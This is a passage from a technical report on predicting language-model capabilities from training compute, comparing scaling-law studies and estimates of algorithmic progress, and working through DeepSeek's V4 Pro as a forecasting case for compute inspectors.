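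The lowest error they typically achieved was about 4%. They doubt that anyone can do much better, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Loss falls very slowly with compute, so a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. With the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues, a 4% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in compute, and a 15% difference to a factor of at least 16.

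Choshen and colleagues also tried borrowing the effect of model size from another family and fitting only the remaining numbers to the new one, which resembles the outsider's use of a common slope. For OLMo, an openly documented family, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from a single smaller model and its checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). For Meta's older OPT family, they predicted the loss of a 175-billion-parameter model. The error was 37% when they started from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion. For comparison, assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18% across all families. The borrowed slope can therefore work very well or fail completely, and it is more likely to fail over a long extrapolation. Choshen is also an author of *Sloth*,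 so the two papers are not fully independent, although one uses losses and the other benchmark scores.

Other things being equal, Choshen and colleagues got better predictions from models close in size to the target. But several small models could be more useful than one large one, because using several averages out random variation. In a small family, a single outlier could ruin the fit. Using more compute for the calibration models didn't reliably improve predictions.

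The scores that Ruan and colleagues compiled allow a small test of this advice on MMLU. They cover seven of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters and scored 77%. The table shows predictions of that score from a straight line in log-odds, fitted to some of the smaller models and corrected for guessing.

| Models in the fit (parameters) | Target's compute relative to the largest of them | Predicted score |
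|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion | 22 times | 83% |
| All six smaller models | 1.7 times | 79% |
| 7, 14 and 32 billion | 1.7 times | 78% |

The three smallest models give a line that is too steep, and the three nearest ones do slightly better than all six. But even a forecast over a short range can miss. For Meta's first Llama family, the same calculation using the models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters predicts 70% for the 65-billion-parameter model, which used only twice the compute of the next largest and scored 64%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and that low score makes the line steeper.

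### Developers' forecasts of their own models

The companies that train the models have forecast much more accurately than outsiders, and across much larger increases in compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The forecast, made shortly after the main run began, was very close to the actual loss.

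OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions, recorded before training finished, were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI said some other abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, models had been getting worse with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

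Meta forecast its flagship's benchmark score in two steps (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It first trained small models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and measured the probability they assigned to a benchmark's correct answers. This probability improves smoothly with compute even while a model chooses the wrong answers, so Meta could extrapolate it to the flagship's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. It then converted the probability into a score, using a relation fitted to both the small models and the older Llama 2 models. The forecast for the harder part of ARC was only slightly too low. However, the flagship scored above 95%, and even a poor forecast of ability produces a small error in the score when the score is that close to the maximum.

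Both companies chose which forecasts to publish, so they may have left out failures. But it's plausible that insiders can forecast over a factor of 1,000 or more, because they have two things that an outsider lacks.

Meta's small runs differed only in scale, while released models in one family often differ in other ways too. According to data from Ruan and colleagues, Alibaba trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on about 4,800 tokens per parameter and the 72-billion-parameter model on about 42. Some of the difference in their scores per unit of compute therefore comes from how Alibaba divided the compute between model size and data. For all its small runs, Meta used the division that gave the lowest loss.

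An outsider can measure the training loss and the probabilities of correct answers on an open-weight model by running it on text the outsider chooses, preferably using a version the developer has not yet tuned to follow instructions. Developers of closed models don't normally let customers see these probabilities for text the customers supply, so the outsider has only the final scores, which are uninformative until a model starts getting answers right.

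Insiders can also watch a training run in progress. Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss is generally predictable about a third of the way through training. A developer that has badly misjudged a run can therefore find out early and change it. An outsider's forecast from the old curve would not reflect the change.

### Tasks that don't scale smoothly

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published scaling data for 46 tasks. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that followed a simple, predictable line as the training loss improved. On others, the scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, changed direction or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different body of text, could change the pattern completely.

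Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and found that a simple power law related compute directly to accuracy on several popular benchmarks. The power law extrapolated better than a two-step forecast like Meta's, in which errors from the two steps add up.

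These results are compatible because Lourie and colleagues counted all the tasks in their data, including ones that small models can hardly do, whereas Krajewski and colleagues used well-known benchmarks and a tightly controlled recipe. An outsider forecasting a rival's next model has better odds than the 39% suggests if it uses broad tests on which the rival's recent models already score in the middle of the range, and worse odds if it cares about one specific task that no model can yet do.

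Ruan and colleagues argue that many apparent jumps are smooth but steep curves, and that a researcher with only about five models spread over many powers of ten in compute can easily miss the steep part. To support this, they predicted where several such jumps would occur, using models that scored only slightly above chance. They again based the predictions on benchmark scores instead of compute.

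For an outsider with an uncertain compute figure, a steep curve can be almost as hard to predict from as a sudden jump. With the fitted slope of 5.5 for three-digit subtraction, an outsider who underestimates a run's compute by a factor of 3 could predict 50% for a model that actually scores 93%. An error of that size is within the range of Epoch AI's best grade.

### A larger run or a new generation

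The most accurate forecasts from compute are all for a larger run with much the same recipe. This is true by design for GPT-4's loss, since OpenAI trained its small models the same way as the large one. It's also true of the *Sloth* tests, in which Maia Polo and colleagues gave each generation its own offset.

The formulas that Ruan and colleagues published in advance were tested on new generations of models, but with those models' benchmark scores already known. So none of these tests covers the case that matters most to an outsider, which is predicting a new generation's capability from its compute alone.

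How much this matters depends on what the rival has released. Developers of open-weight models often publish several sizes. If a small model of the new generation is already public, the outsider can fit a new offset to it. The results in *Sloth* suggest that the outsider's forecast for a larger model would then miss by about 4 or 5 points on a typical benchmark, provided the compute figure is right and the gap in size isn't enormous.

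If the whole new generation is still secret, the outsider has to use the previous generation's offset. Forecasts from a single common curve, which used no information about the family, had errors of 7.8 points on the older benchmarks and 4.9 on the newer ones. Adding the old offset should reduce these errors if the developer's advantage lasts from one generation to the next, but could increase them if the developer has changed its methods a great deal.

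## Studies of whether the curve holds over time

Studies seem to conflict on whether a rival's old offset still applies to its new generation of models. A large study fitted curves to models from one period, tested them on models from the next, and found that most of the curves held. But several estimates of progress in training methods suggest that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls at least threefold a year, which would make any curve outdated within months.

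### Curves tested on the next period's models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 5,000 open-weight models, mostly from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and tested roughly 2,400 more themselves. They wanted to know what a developer can achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute and good later training. So they fitted a curve near the top of the scores, not through the middle, and called it a capability boundary:

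boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Here *y₀* is the lowest level of the curve and *y₀ + L* the highest, so the curve can flatten below 100%. At each level of compute, 98% of models should score below the curve. Zhang and colleagues avoided fitting the best scores because one odd model could distort the curve. For example, a third-party modification of a small Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

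The study divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: one ending in June 2024, then one for each quarter through March 2025. It fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and calculated the share of the next period's models that scored below it. The coverage error is the difference between that share and the intended 98%.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP (all periods) | Result on the next period's models |
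|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 70% | Coverage error within 2 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 56% | Within 2 points |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Within 2 points |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Too many models above the curve in the earliest test |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 54% | The same, but more strongly |

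A coverage error of 2 points can mean that 4% of the new models score above the curve, twice the intended 2%. If the curve is too high, the error can never exceed 2 points, because at most 100% of the models can be below it, so a curve that was far too high would also pass. Zhang and colleagues used a second measure that takes distance from the curve into account, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. But it penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below, so it is also a weak test of whether the curve is too high. A flat line, which predicts the same score at every level of compute, had an average coverage error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curves.

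The tests also cover very short intervals. If developers became three times as efficient every year, their efficiency would grow by a factor of only 1.3 in a quarter. With the common slope of about 0.8, that would raise a score of 50% by roughly 2 points. Even a sixteenfold annual gain would add only about 6 points in a quarter. The curve could therefore look stable from one quarter to the next and still drift substantially over a year.

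Most of the later models were also built on older base models. Zhang and colleagues list the base models that people modified most often in each period. Of the 1,115 models in the last period with a listed base, 1,000 had a base already listed for an earlier period, and 197 came from Llama-3-8B alone. The tests therefore mostly measured whether people had found better ways to modify old models, but an outsider needs to know what happens when a developer trains a new one from scratch.

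The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves provide a longer check. They came out between April 2024 and March 2026, many of them after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, and included new families such as Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard still lay above the best of these models on most tasks, with the main exceptions in mathematics. This is better evidence of stability, since a threefold annual gain would have raised a score of 50% to about 59% over this period. But relatively few of the models were built on new base models. In a breakdown of 1,346 of them by family, the clearly new families listed separately account for only 171, all with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Where a boundary stayed above all the new models, it may also have been too high to begin with.

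On MATH Level 5, the boundary rose steadily. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary against model size and date. They estimated that, from the start of their data to the end, the score attainable with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the rise probably reflects developers training models of the same size on more text, which takes more compute. Even so, forecasts of mathematical ability from an old curve are likely to be too low.

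Whether the curve holds also depends on which tests are used. On an older version of the leaderboard, the boundaries for GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose a lot between the first two periods, and by the third all the benchmarks had saturated. Zhang and colleagues also examined a smaller set of frontier models, including closed ones. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, clearly rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics olympiad paper did not, so an outsider would have no usable curve for those two tests.

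### Why a stable boundary does not mean a stable rival

These boundaries pool all developers, so one developer can change a great deal without moving them. Suppose a rival's models at 10²⁴ FLOP used to score 40% on MMLU-Pro and its new ones score 55%. With the common slope, the rival has become about six times as efficient. Both scores are below the 56% boundary, so the boundary would not move, even though a curve fitted to the rival's earlier models would be badly wrong for its new ones.

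A pooled boundary is still useful as a ceiling. Inspectors who cannot account for some compute, and know little about the rival, could use it to estimate what a very good model trained with that much compute would score. A closed developer with better methods could exceed that estimate, because the boundary reflects what the makers of open-weight models have achieved.

The other limitation is that Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only at levels of compute found in both periods. They did this to avoid extrapolation, so the tests provide no evidence about a run larger than any calibration model. The errors they found were concentrated in a few groups of models at medium to high compute, the part of the range closest to the larger runs such a forecast would cover.

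A new training recipe could shift the boundary upwards. Zhang and colleagues point out that too many models would then lie above the old curve in the next period. The outsider would see this warning only after developers had released those models.

### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Researchers often call this kind of improvement algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. They express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year.

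| Source | Annual factor | Models covered | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given level of performance |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | 2022–2025 | Average models at equal compute, with the developer held fixed |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6 | Recent models with a capability index | Index scores after subtracting the effect of compute |
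| MIRI | 16–60 | 2023–2025 | The cheapest model so far to reach a given score |

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study that Ho also led. Ho's team analysed hundreds of models and estimated that the compute requirement had halved about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000 times. Scher and Thiergart use this rate in their work on verification and conclude that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute to catch a model of a given capability. But the study covers only pre-training, and most of the period it examined came before chatbots and reasoning models.

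Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 7.5 times between their first and last release periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is about 3.5 times a year. For MATH Level 5, the shared gain was 11 times, or about 4.4 times a year. These figures are the most relevant for an outsider who has already fitted a rival's offset, because they exclude differences between developers.

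In the regression, models from the second period are 0.702 higher in log-odds than models from the first at equal compute, and models from the third are 0.692 higher than models from the first. The whole estimated gain therefore came between the first two periods, with none in the roughly nine months between the second and third. The standard errors are large enough that the regression could have missed a moderate gain in those nine months, but the data don't show steady progress.

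The gain also depends heavily on the slope. The 122 models from major developers give a shared gain of only 2.2 times over the same 20 months. The larger half of those models gives a gain of 51 times, or about 11 times a year, mostly because the fitted slope in that half is very flat.

Ho and colleagues ran into the same problem with their estimate of about 6 a year. They modelled a model's capability as

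capability = k × log C + b

where *k* is the slope and *b* is the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* from models that shared a recipe, then used it to calculate *b* for all the others and measured how *b* rose over time. The slope came from just 12 Llama models in three generations, which explains much of the wide error range. If the true slope were half as steep, the same rise in *b* would mean 36 times a year instead of 6. If it were twice as steep, the figure would be about 2.4.

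As a check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. They considered this method quite unreliable because they had little data.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, thought the direct method deserved more weight. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies that method to a larger set of models, scored on an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, the team identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute against release date. The median estimate across levels was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a subjectively weighted average was about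 60-fold.

The estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The highest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, which is too soon for methods to have improved tenfold. One commenter argued that the whole result depended on such compute-heavy models. The team reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the commenter withdrew that objection.

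The team's overall estimate, which also drew on other research, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The commenter still thought the method unreliable but forecast a fairly similar rate, a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one score level.

### Which rate applies to a rival

Unlike the small estimates, the large ones measure what the MIRI post calls catch-up progress, meaning how quickly somebody can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. The record for the least compute can pass from an inefficient developer to an efficient one, and the compute requirement then falls even if neither has improved. Since the method looks only for the model that used the least compute, underestimating one model's compute can also set a false record.

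In an example of the switch between developers from Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed for a corrected MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of about 8,000. Shared progress contributed 0.7 in log-odds to the 50-fold drop, and the difference between Nvidia's and Google's offsets contributed 0.8, so an outsider calibrating a curve for Google would have been wrong to expect a 50-fold gain from Google. The compute figure for Minitron 4B probably omits compute spent on a larger model from which Nvidia derived it, because the figure implies only about 100 billion training tokens, very few for a model with 4 billion parameters.

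Catch-up progress includes gains from learning from stronger models through distillation and synthetic data, so catch-up rates may be quite accurate for a rival that trails the leaders. A developer at the frontier has no stronger public model to learn from, so its gains are likely to be slower. The outsider should therefore determine whether the rival is at the frontier before choosing a rate.

The higher estimates also count gains from post-training and from letting models reason at length before answering. MIRI used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, but its compute figures generally covered only pre-training. Some of the apparent saving is therefore compute that the developer or user used elsewhere. An outsider whose compute figures have the same gap will still see the curve drift, because the rival's next model will score higher than the old curve predicts. If the outsider's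 figures cover all compute, including these gains in the drift would count some of the improvement twice.

Estimates made by other methods mostly support the lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an estimate of about 3× a year, which researchers derived from the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware, and a guess of 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the decline at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data. If so, a developer's rate may depend heavily on data that others can't copy, and an industry average would be a poor guide to it.

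None of these rates describes a single developer's drift. Mertens and colleagues could not test for that because they had too few models per company. For a developer at the frontier, a rate of 3 to 6 a year is a reasonable starting assumption, and the outsider should also check how the forecast changes at 16.

### What a nine-month-old calibration misses

If a developer becomes *r* times as efficient each year, a curve that is *m* months old understates the developer's effective compute by a factor of

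r^(m / 12)

The table applies this to each rate. The third column gives the expected score, with a slope of 0.8, for a model that the old curve predicts will score 50%.

| Annual gain | Factor missed after 9 months | Expected score instead of 50% | Factor missed after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 57% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 61% | 15 |
| 16 | 8 | 67% | 64 |
| 60 | 22 | 74% | 465 |

If inspectors can't account for 10²⁵ FLOP and the rival's compute efficiency has been improving sixfold a year, they should look up 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a nine-month-old curve.

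The age of a calibration is easy to underestimate. With a shared slope, the rival's offset reflects the average date of its calibration models. If the rival released three models at nine-month intervals and the hidden run ends nine months after the last of them, the calibration is 18 months old, and the last column applies. The calibration is older still because the developer finished each model some time before releasing it.

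An outsider can correct for expected drift by adding it to the forecast. If drift is equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute each year and the slope is 0.8, nine months of drift adds 0.47 in log-odds. If the true rate is threefold or sixteenfold a year, the corrected forecast is off by a factor of about 2 in compute. That error is much smaller than the scatter among one developer's models, which by the earlier calculations leaves a 95% uncertainty of a factor of 9 to 27 either way. However, leaving out drift almost always makes the rival look weaker than it is, while scatter can make the next model better or worse than expected.

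The outsider can also use newer models from other developers to estimate how far the common curve has risen since the rival's last release, and move the rival's curve up by the same amount. The adjusted curve would then omit only the rival's own departure from the industry trend. This works best if the other developers resemble the rival in size and methods.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these calculations assume that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, and so raises the curve without making it steeper. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. They mainly compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced.

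For each design, they fitted the training curve

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the loss that no model could avoid on their data. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much.

With these two exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 / 0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute *C*. If benchmark scores depend only on the loss, switching from LSTMs to Transformers raises the slope of the compute-to-capability curve by 39%, from 0.8 to about 1.1, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

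Most of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested had no such effect. When they removed four later refinements from the Transformer, including changes to how it represents word order and how fast it learns, the exponent only fell from 0.093 to 0.089. Most individual refinements cut compute by less than a factor of 2. Their gains also overlapped. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

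Another gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Later researchers found that model size and data should grow together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, and more for larger runs.

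The estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023, based on extrapolation, is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. These totals are very uncertain because the largest Transformer tested had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several powers of ten in compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from about 500 to 36,000 times, even when the curves still match the measured loss at small scale. The experiments also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning. The finding that some gains grow with scale is more reliable than the estimated size of the gains.

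Historical rates may therefore be a poor guide to a rival's next model, because a developer can switch from LSTMs to Transformers only once. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large sparse Transformers, whose efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% each year while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. The outsider's calibration models already use modern methods, so the relevant rate is the improvement over those methods, which could be lower than a rate measured from a 2012 baseline.

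If a rival does find a method whose benefits grow with scale, tests of its small models will miss much of the gain. Suppose the invented rival's new method multiplies effective compute by 1.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 6 at 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who tested a small public model from the new generation would raise the rival's offset by 0.14 and predict a score of about 90% for the large run. The large model's logit would actually rise by 0.62, giving an expected score of 93%. Testing the small model is still better than relying on the previous generation, which gave 88%, but it captures less than a quarter of the improvement in log-odds.

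There is some sign of this in the benchmark data. Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary in mathematics rose mainly among models with high compute, with little evidence of improvement among smaller ones. When they fitted the boundary against model size, the effect of size also increased over time, from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from zero to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. The early values may be low because few models of any size could do these tests at first. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope on MMLU-Pro changed, but their test was too weak to tell.

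Gundlach and colleagues argue that gains of this kind favour developers with large compute budgets, even if everyone uses the same methods. A rival that scales up faster than the reference group would then appear to improve its offset without having discovered anything itself. To distinguish this effect from real drift, the outsider would need to compare the rival with developers that train at a similar scale.

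## One developer's models in sequence

DeepSeek has published enough about its models for an outsider to apply the whole method and check the result. Its technical reports give parameter and token counts for each new base model, the raw model that comes out of pre-training, and Epoch AI has given most of DeepSeek's models an ECI. In April 2026 the company released V4 Pro, which used about three times as much pre-training compute as any of its earlier models. An outsider could have fitted a curve to those earlier models, predicted V4 Pro's capability from its compute and compared the prediction with independent tests. The forecasts below are calculations from public figures, not published results.

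### DeepSeek's models before V4

All the scores in this table come from one edition of Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Released | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Compute with later training (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 124.4 | 120.7–128.7 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 | 130.2–137.9 |
| R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 | 137.4–145.2 |
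| V3, March update | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 137.2 | 134.7–142.6 |
| R1, May update (reasoning) | May 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| V3.2 (reasoning) | December 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3.2 on V3, so every model in the table after V2 comes from the same pre-training run. Yet V3.2 scored 13.3 points higher than V3. Half of that gain came within a month, when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. The other half came over the next ten months, as the company improved its later training. A curve of score against pre-training compute can't show this gain, because these models all have the same pre-training compute.

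The choice of edition also matters. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI scored V3.2 at 144.6 instead of 146.5 and gave the December and March versions of V3 a single score of 136.5. An outsider who used 136.5 for the original V3 would have started 3.4 points too high.

### A slope in index points

To convert ECI points into compute, the outsider needs the slope of the ECI against compute. The outsider can't estimate it from DeepSeek's own models, because they cover only two levels of pre-training compute. Meta's Llama models are better suited, because Meta released several sizes in each generation. One fit covers 13 Llama models from four generations, with a shared slope and a separate offset for each generation. Its slope is about 10 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. When each generation is fitted separately, the slopes range from 6.5 to 12.8.

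At a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 3-point gap is equivalent to using twice the compute. The 13.3-point gap between V3 and V3.2 is equivalent to using 21 times as much.

### V4 Pro's compute and score

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives V4 Pro 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. The usual rule puts its pre-training compute at

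6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is also Epoch AI's figure. That is 2.9 times V3's pre-training compute, and most of the increase went into data. DeepSeek used 2.2 times as many tokens and 1.3 times as many active parameters.

Epoch AI's table has no ECI for V4 Pro, so the outsider has to estimate it from other tests. The best independent evidence is from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it to be about 8 months behind the frontier. The leading model eight months earlier was GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150.

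CAISI's scores for individual models lead to a similar estimate. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), an online summary of the evaluation, CAISI combined 16 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which V4 Pro scored 800, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 749 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 999. GPT-5.4 mini has an ECI of 148.7 and Opus 4.6 has one of 155.3. Linear interpolation between them gives V4 Pro an ECI of 150.1.

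A ranking by Artificial Analysis, a separate testing company, agrees fairly well. Its *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) ranked V4 Pro second among open-weight models, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has an ECI of 151.6.

Some of DeepSeek's own claims imply a higher ECI. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 on standard reasoning benchmarks, which would put its ECI between 154 and 156. But the same report places it below Claude Opus 4.5, which has an ECI of 149.9, in an internal test of agentic work. About 150 is a reasonable estimate of V4 Pro's overall ECI, though it could be off by several points.

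The results behind the average are also very uneven. In CAISI's tests, as Doolpa reports them, V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics competition. On a private software-engineering benchmark, whose problems DeepSeek could not have trained on, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

### The forecasts compared with the result

Each forecast takes an earlier model's ECI and adds 10 × log₁₀ of the ratio between V4 Pro's pre-training compute and that model's. This adds 4.7 points to any model built on V3 and 9.9 points to V2. Forecasts that use several models average the results. Two more forecasts in the table use a slope fitted only to DeepSeek's models.

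| Models used | Slope | Forecast ECI | Actual (about 150) minus forecast | Gap as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 10 | 151 | −1 | 0.8 |
| V2, V3, R1, V3.2 | 10 | 142 | +8 | 6 |
| V2, V3 | 10 | 136 | +14 | 25 |
| V3, March update | 10 | 142 | +8 | 6 |
| V2, V3, R1, V3.2 | DeepSeek's own (30) | 154 | −4 | 0.4 |
| V2, V3 | DeepSeek's own (17) | 141 | +9 | 8 |

The forecast for V4 Pro based on only the newest earlier model was almost exactly right. Averaging four models gave a forecast 8 points too low, although averaging should reduce the error if the developer's offset is constant. V4 Pro performed as well as the averaged curve predicts for a model with six times its compute. An inspector who relied on the average would have expected V4 Pro to be little better than V3.2's predecessors from mid-2025.

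The averaged forecast is too low because it relies on older models, released on average about 15 months before V4 Pro. A miss of 8 points over 15 months is equivalent to efficiency growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is within the 3- to 6-fold range that the broader studies suggest for recent models. If the outsider had allowed for efficiency growth at those rates, the forecast would have been between 148 and 152.

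Leaving out the reasoning models makes the forecast much worse. With only V2 and V3, the gap is 14 points, or a factor of 25 in compute. Some of this is again due to age, but comparing models released close together shows the effect of reasoning more directly. R1, released within a month of V3, scored 6.7 points higher, and the May update of R1 scored 5.0 points higher than the March update of V3. Reasoning therefore raised scores by about as much as a 3- to 5-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. Epoch AI found a similar split across the industry. Since September 2024, the best non-reasoning models have gained only 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole.

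The slopes of 30 and 17 are steep because they include DeepSeek's gains from better methods. The slope of 30 predicts V4 Pro's score fairly well, but it would badly overestimate the score of a model trained secretly with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2025. It would predict about 170, whereas adding 10 points to V3.2's score gives 156.

The forecast from V3.2 succeeded partly by luck. V3.2's own 90% interval alone gives forecasts from 148 to 157. The forecast also assumed no drift in the nearly five months before V4 Pro came out. Between R1 and V3.2, DeepSeek had been gaining 7.6 points a year at the same pre-training compute, and continuing at that rate would have put V4 Pro at 154. V4 Pro may therefore have scored slightly low for its compute, but the estimate of its score is too rough to tell.

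### How much DeepSeek changed between V3 and V4

V4 was a hard test of whether an old offset still applies, because DeepSeek changed most of the model's design and training. It more than doubled the training data, and added long documents and examples of models working as agents. It redesigned the attention layers so that the model can handle a million tokens at a time, and changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. Artificial Analysis called V4 DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3. A forecast from V3.2 still came close, which suggests that an offset can survive large technical changes, although the effects of several changes may have cancelled out.

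A smaller model from the same generation gives some evidence that pre-training itself became more efficient. V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which makes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter less than V3. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in the company's internal tests. This comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, so the gain must come from better data, architecture or optimisation. A model that only matched V3 with a quarter less compute would be 1.3 times as efficient, so that figure is a lower limit on the gain.

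DeepSeek's efficiency then changed again within the V4 generation. In July 2026 it announced an update to V4 Flash with the same number of parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model's score rose 17 percentage points, to 79%, on a test of command-line work and 8 points, to 31%, on a test of banking tasks. The new version also made up facts less often but was no more accurate on knowledge questions. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek kept the same pre-trained model and improved its later training. An outsider's estimate calibrated on the April version would have been well out of date three months later.

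If V4 Pro improves in the same way, its April score understates what DeepSeek can get from 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers often improve a base model for a year after its first release, as DeepSeek did with V3. An outsider should therefore compare models at the same stage, using either the first version of each or the latest. The forecast above extrapolated from the last major version built on V3 to the first version of V4, which may be why it needed no correction for drift.

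### Llama and Qwen across generations

The same calculation is possible for Meta and Alibaba. Each row below shows a model's score predicted from an earlier model by the same company, again using a slope of 10 and scores from one edition of Epoch AI's table.

| Earlier model | Later model | Change in compute | Forecast ECI | Actual ECI | Gap as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-65B | Llama-2-70B | × 1.5 | 111.0 | 113.1 | 1.6 |
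| Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-70B | × 9.8 | 123.0 | 122.7 | 0.9 |
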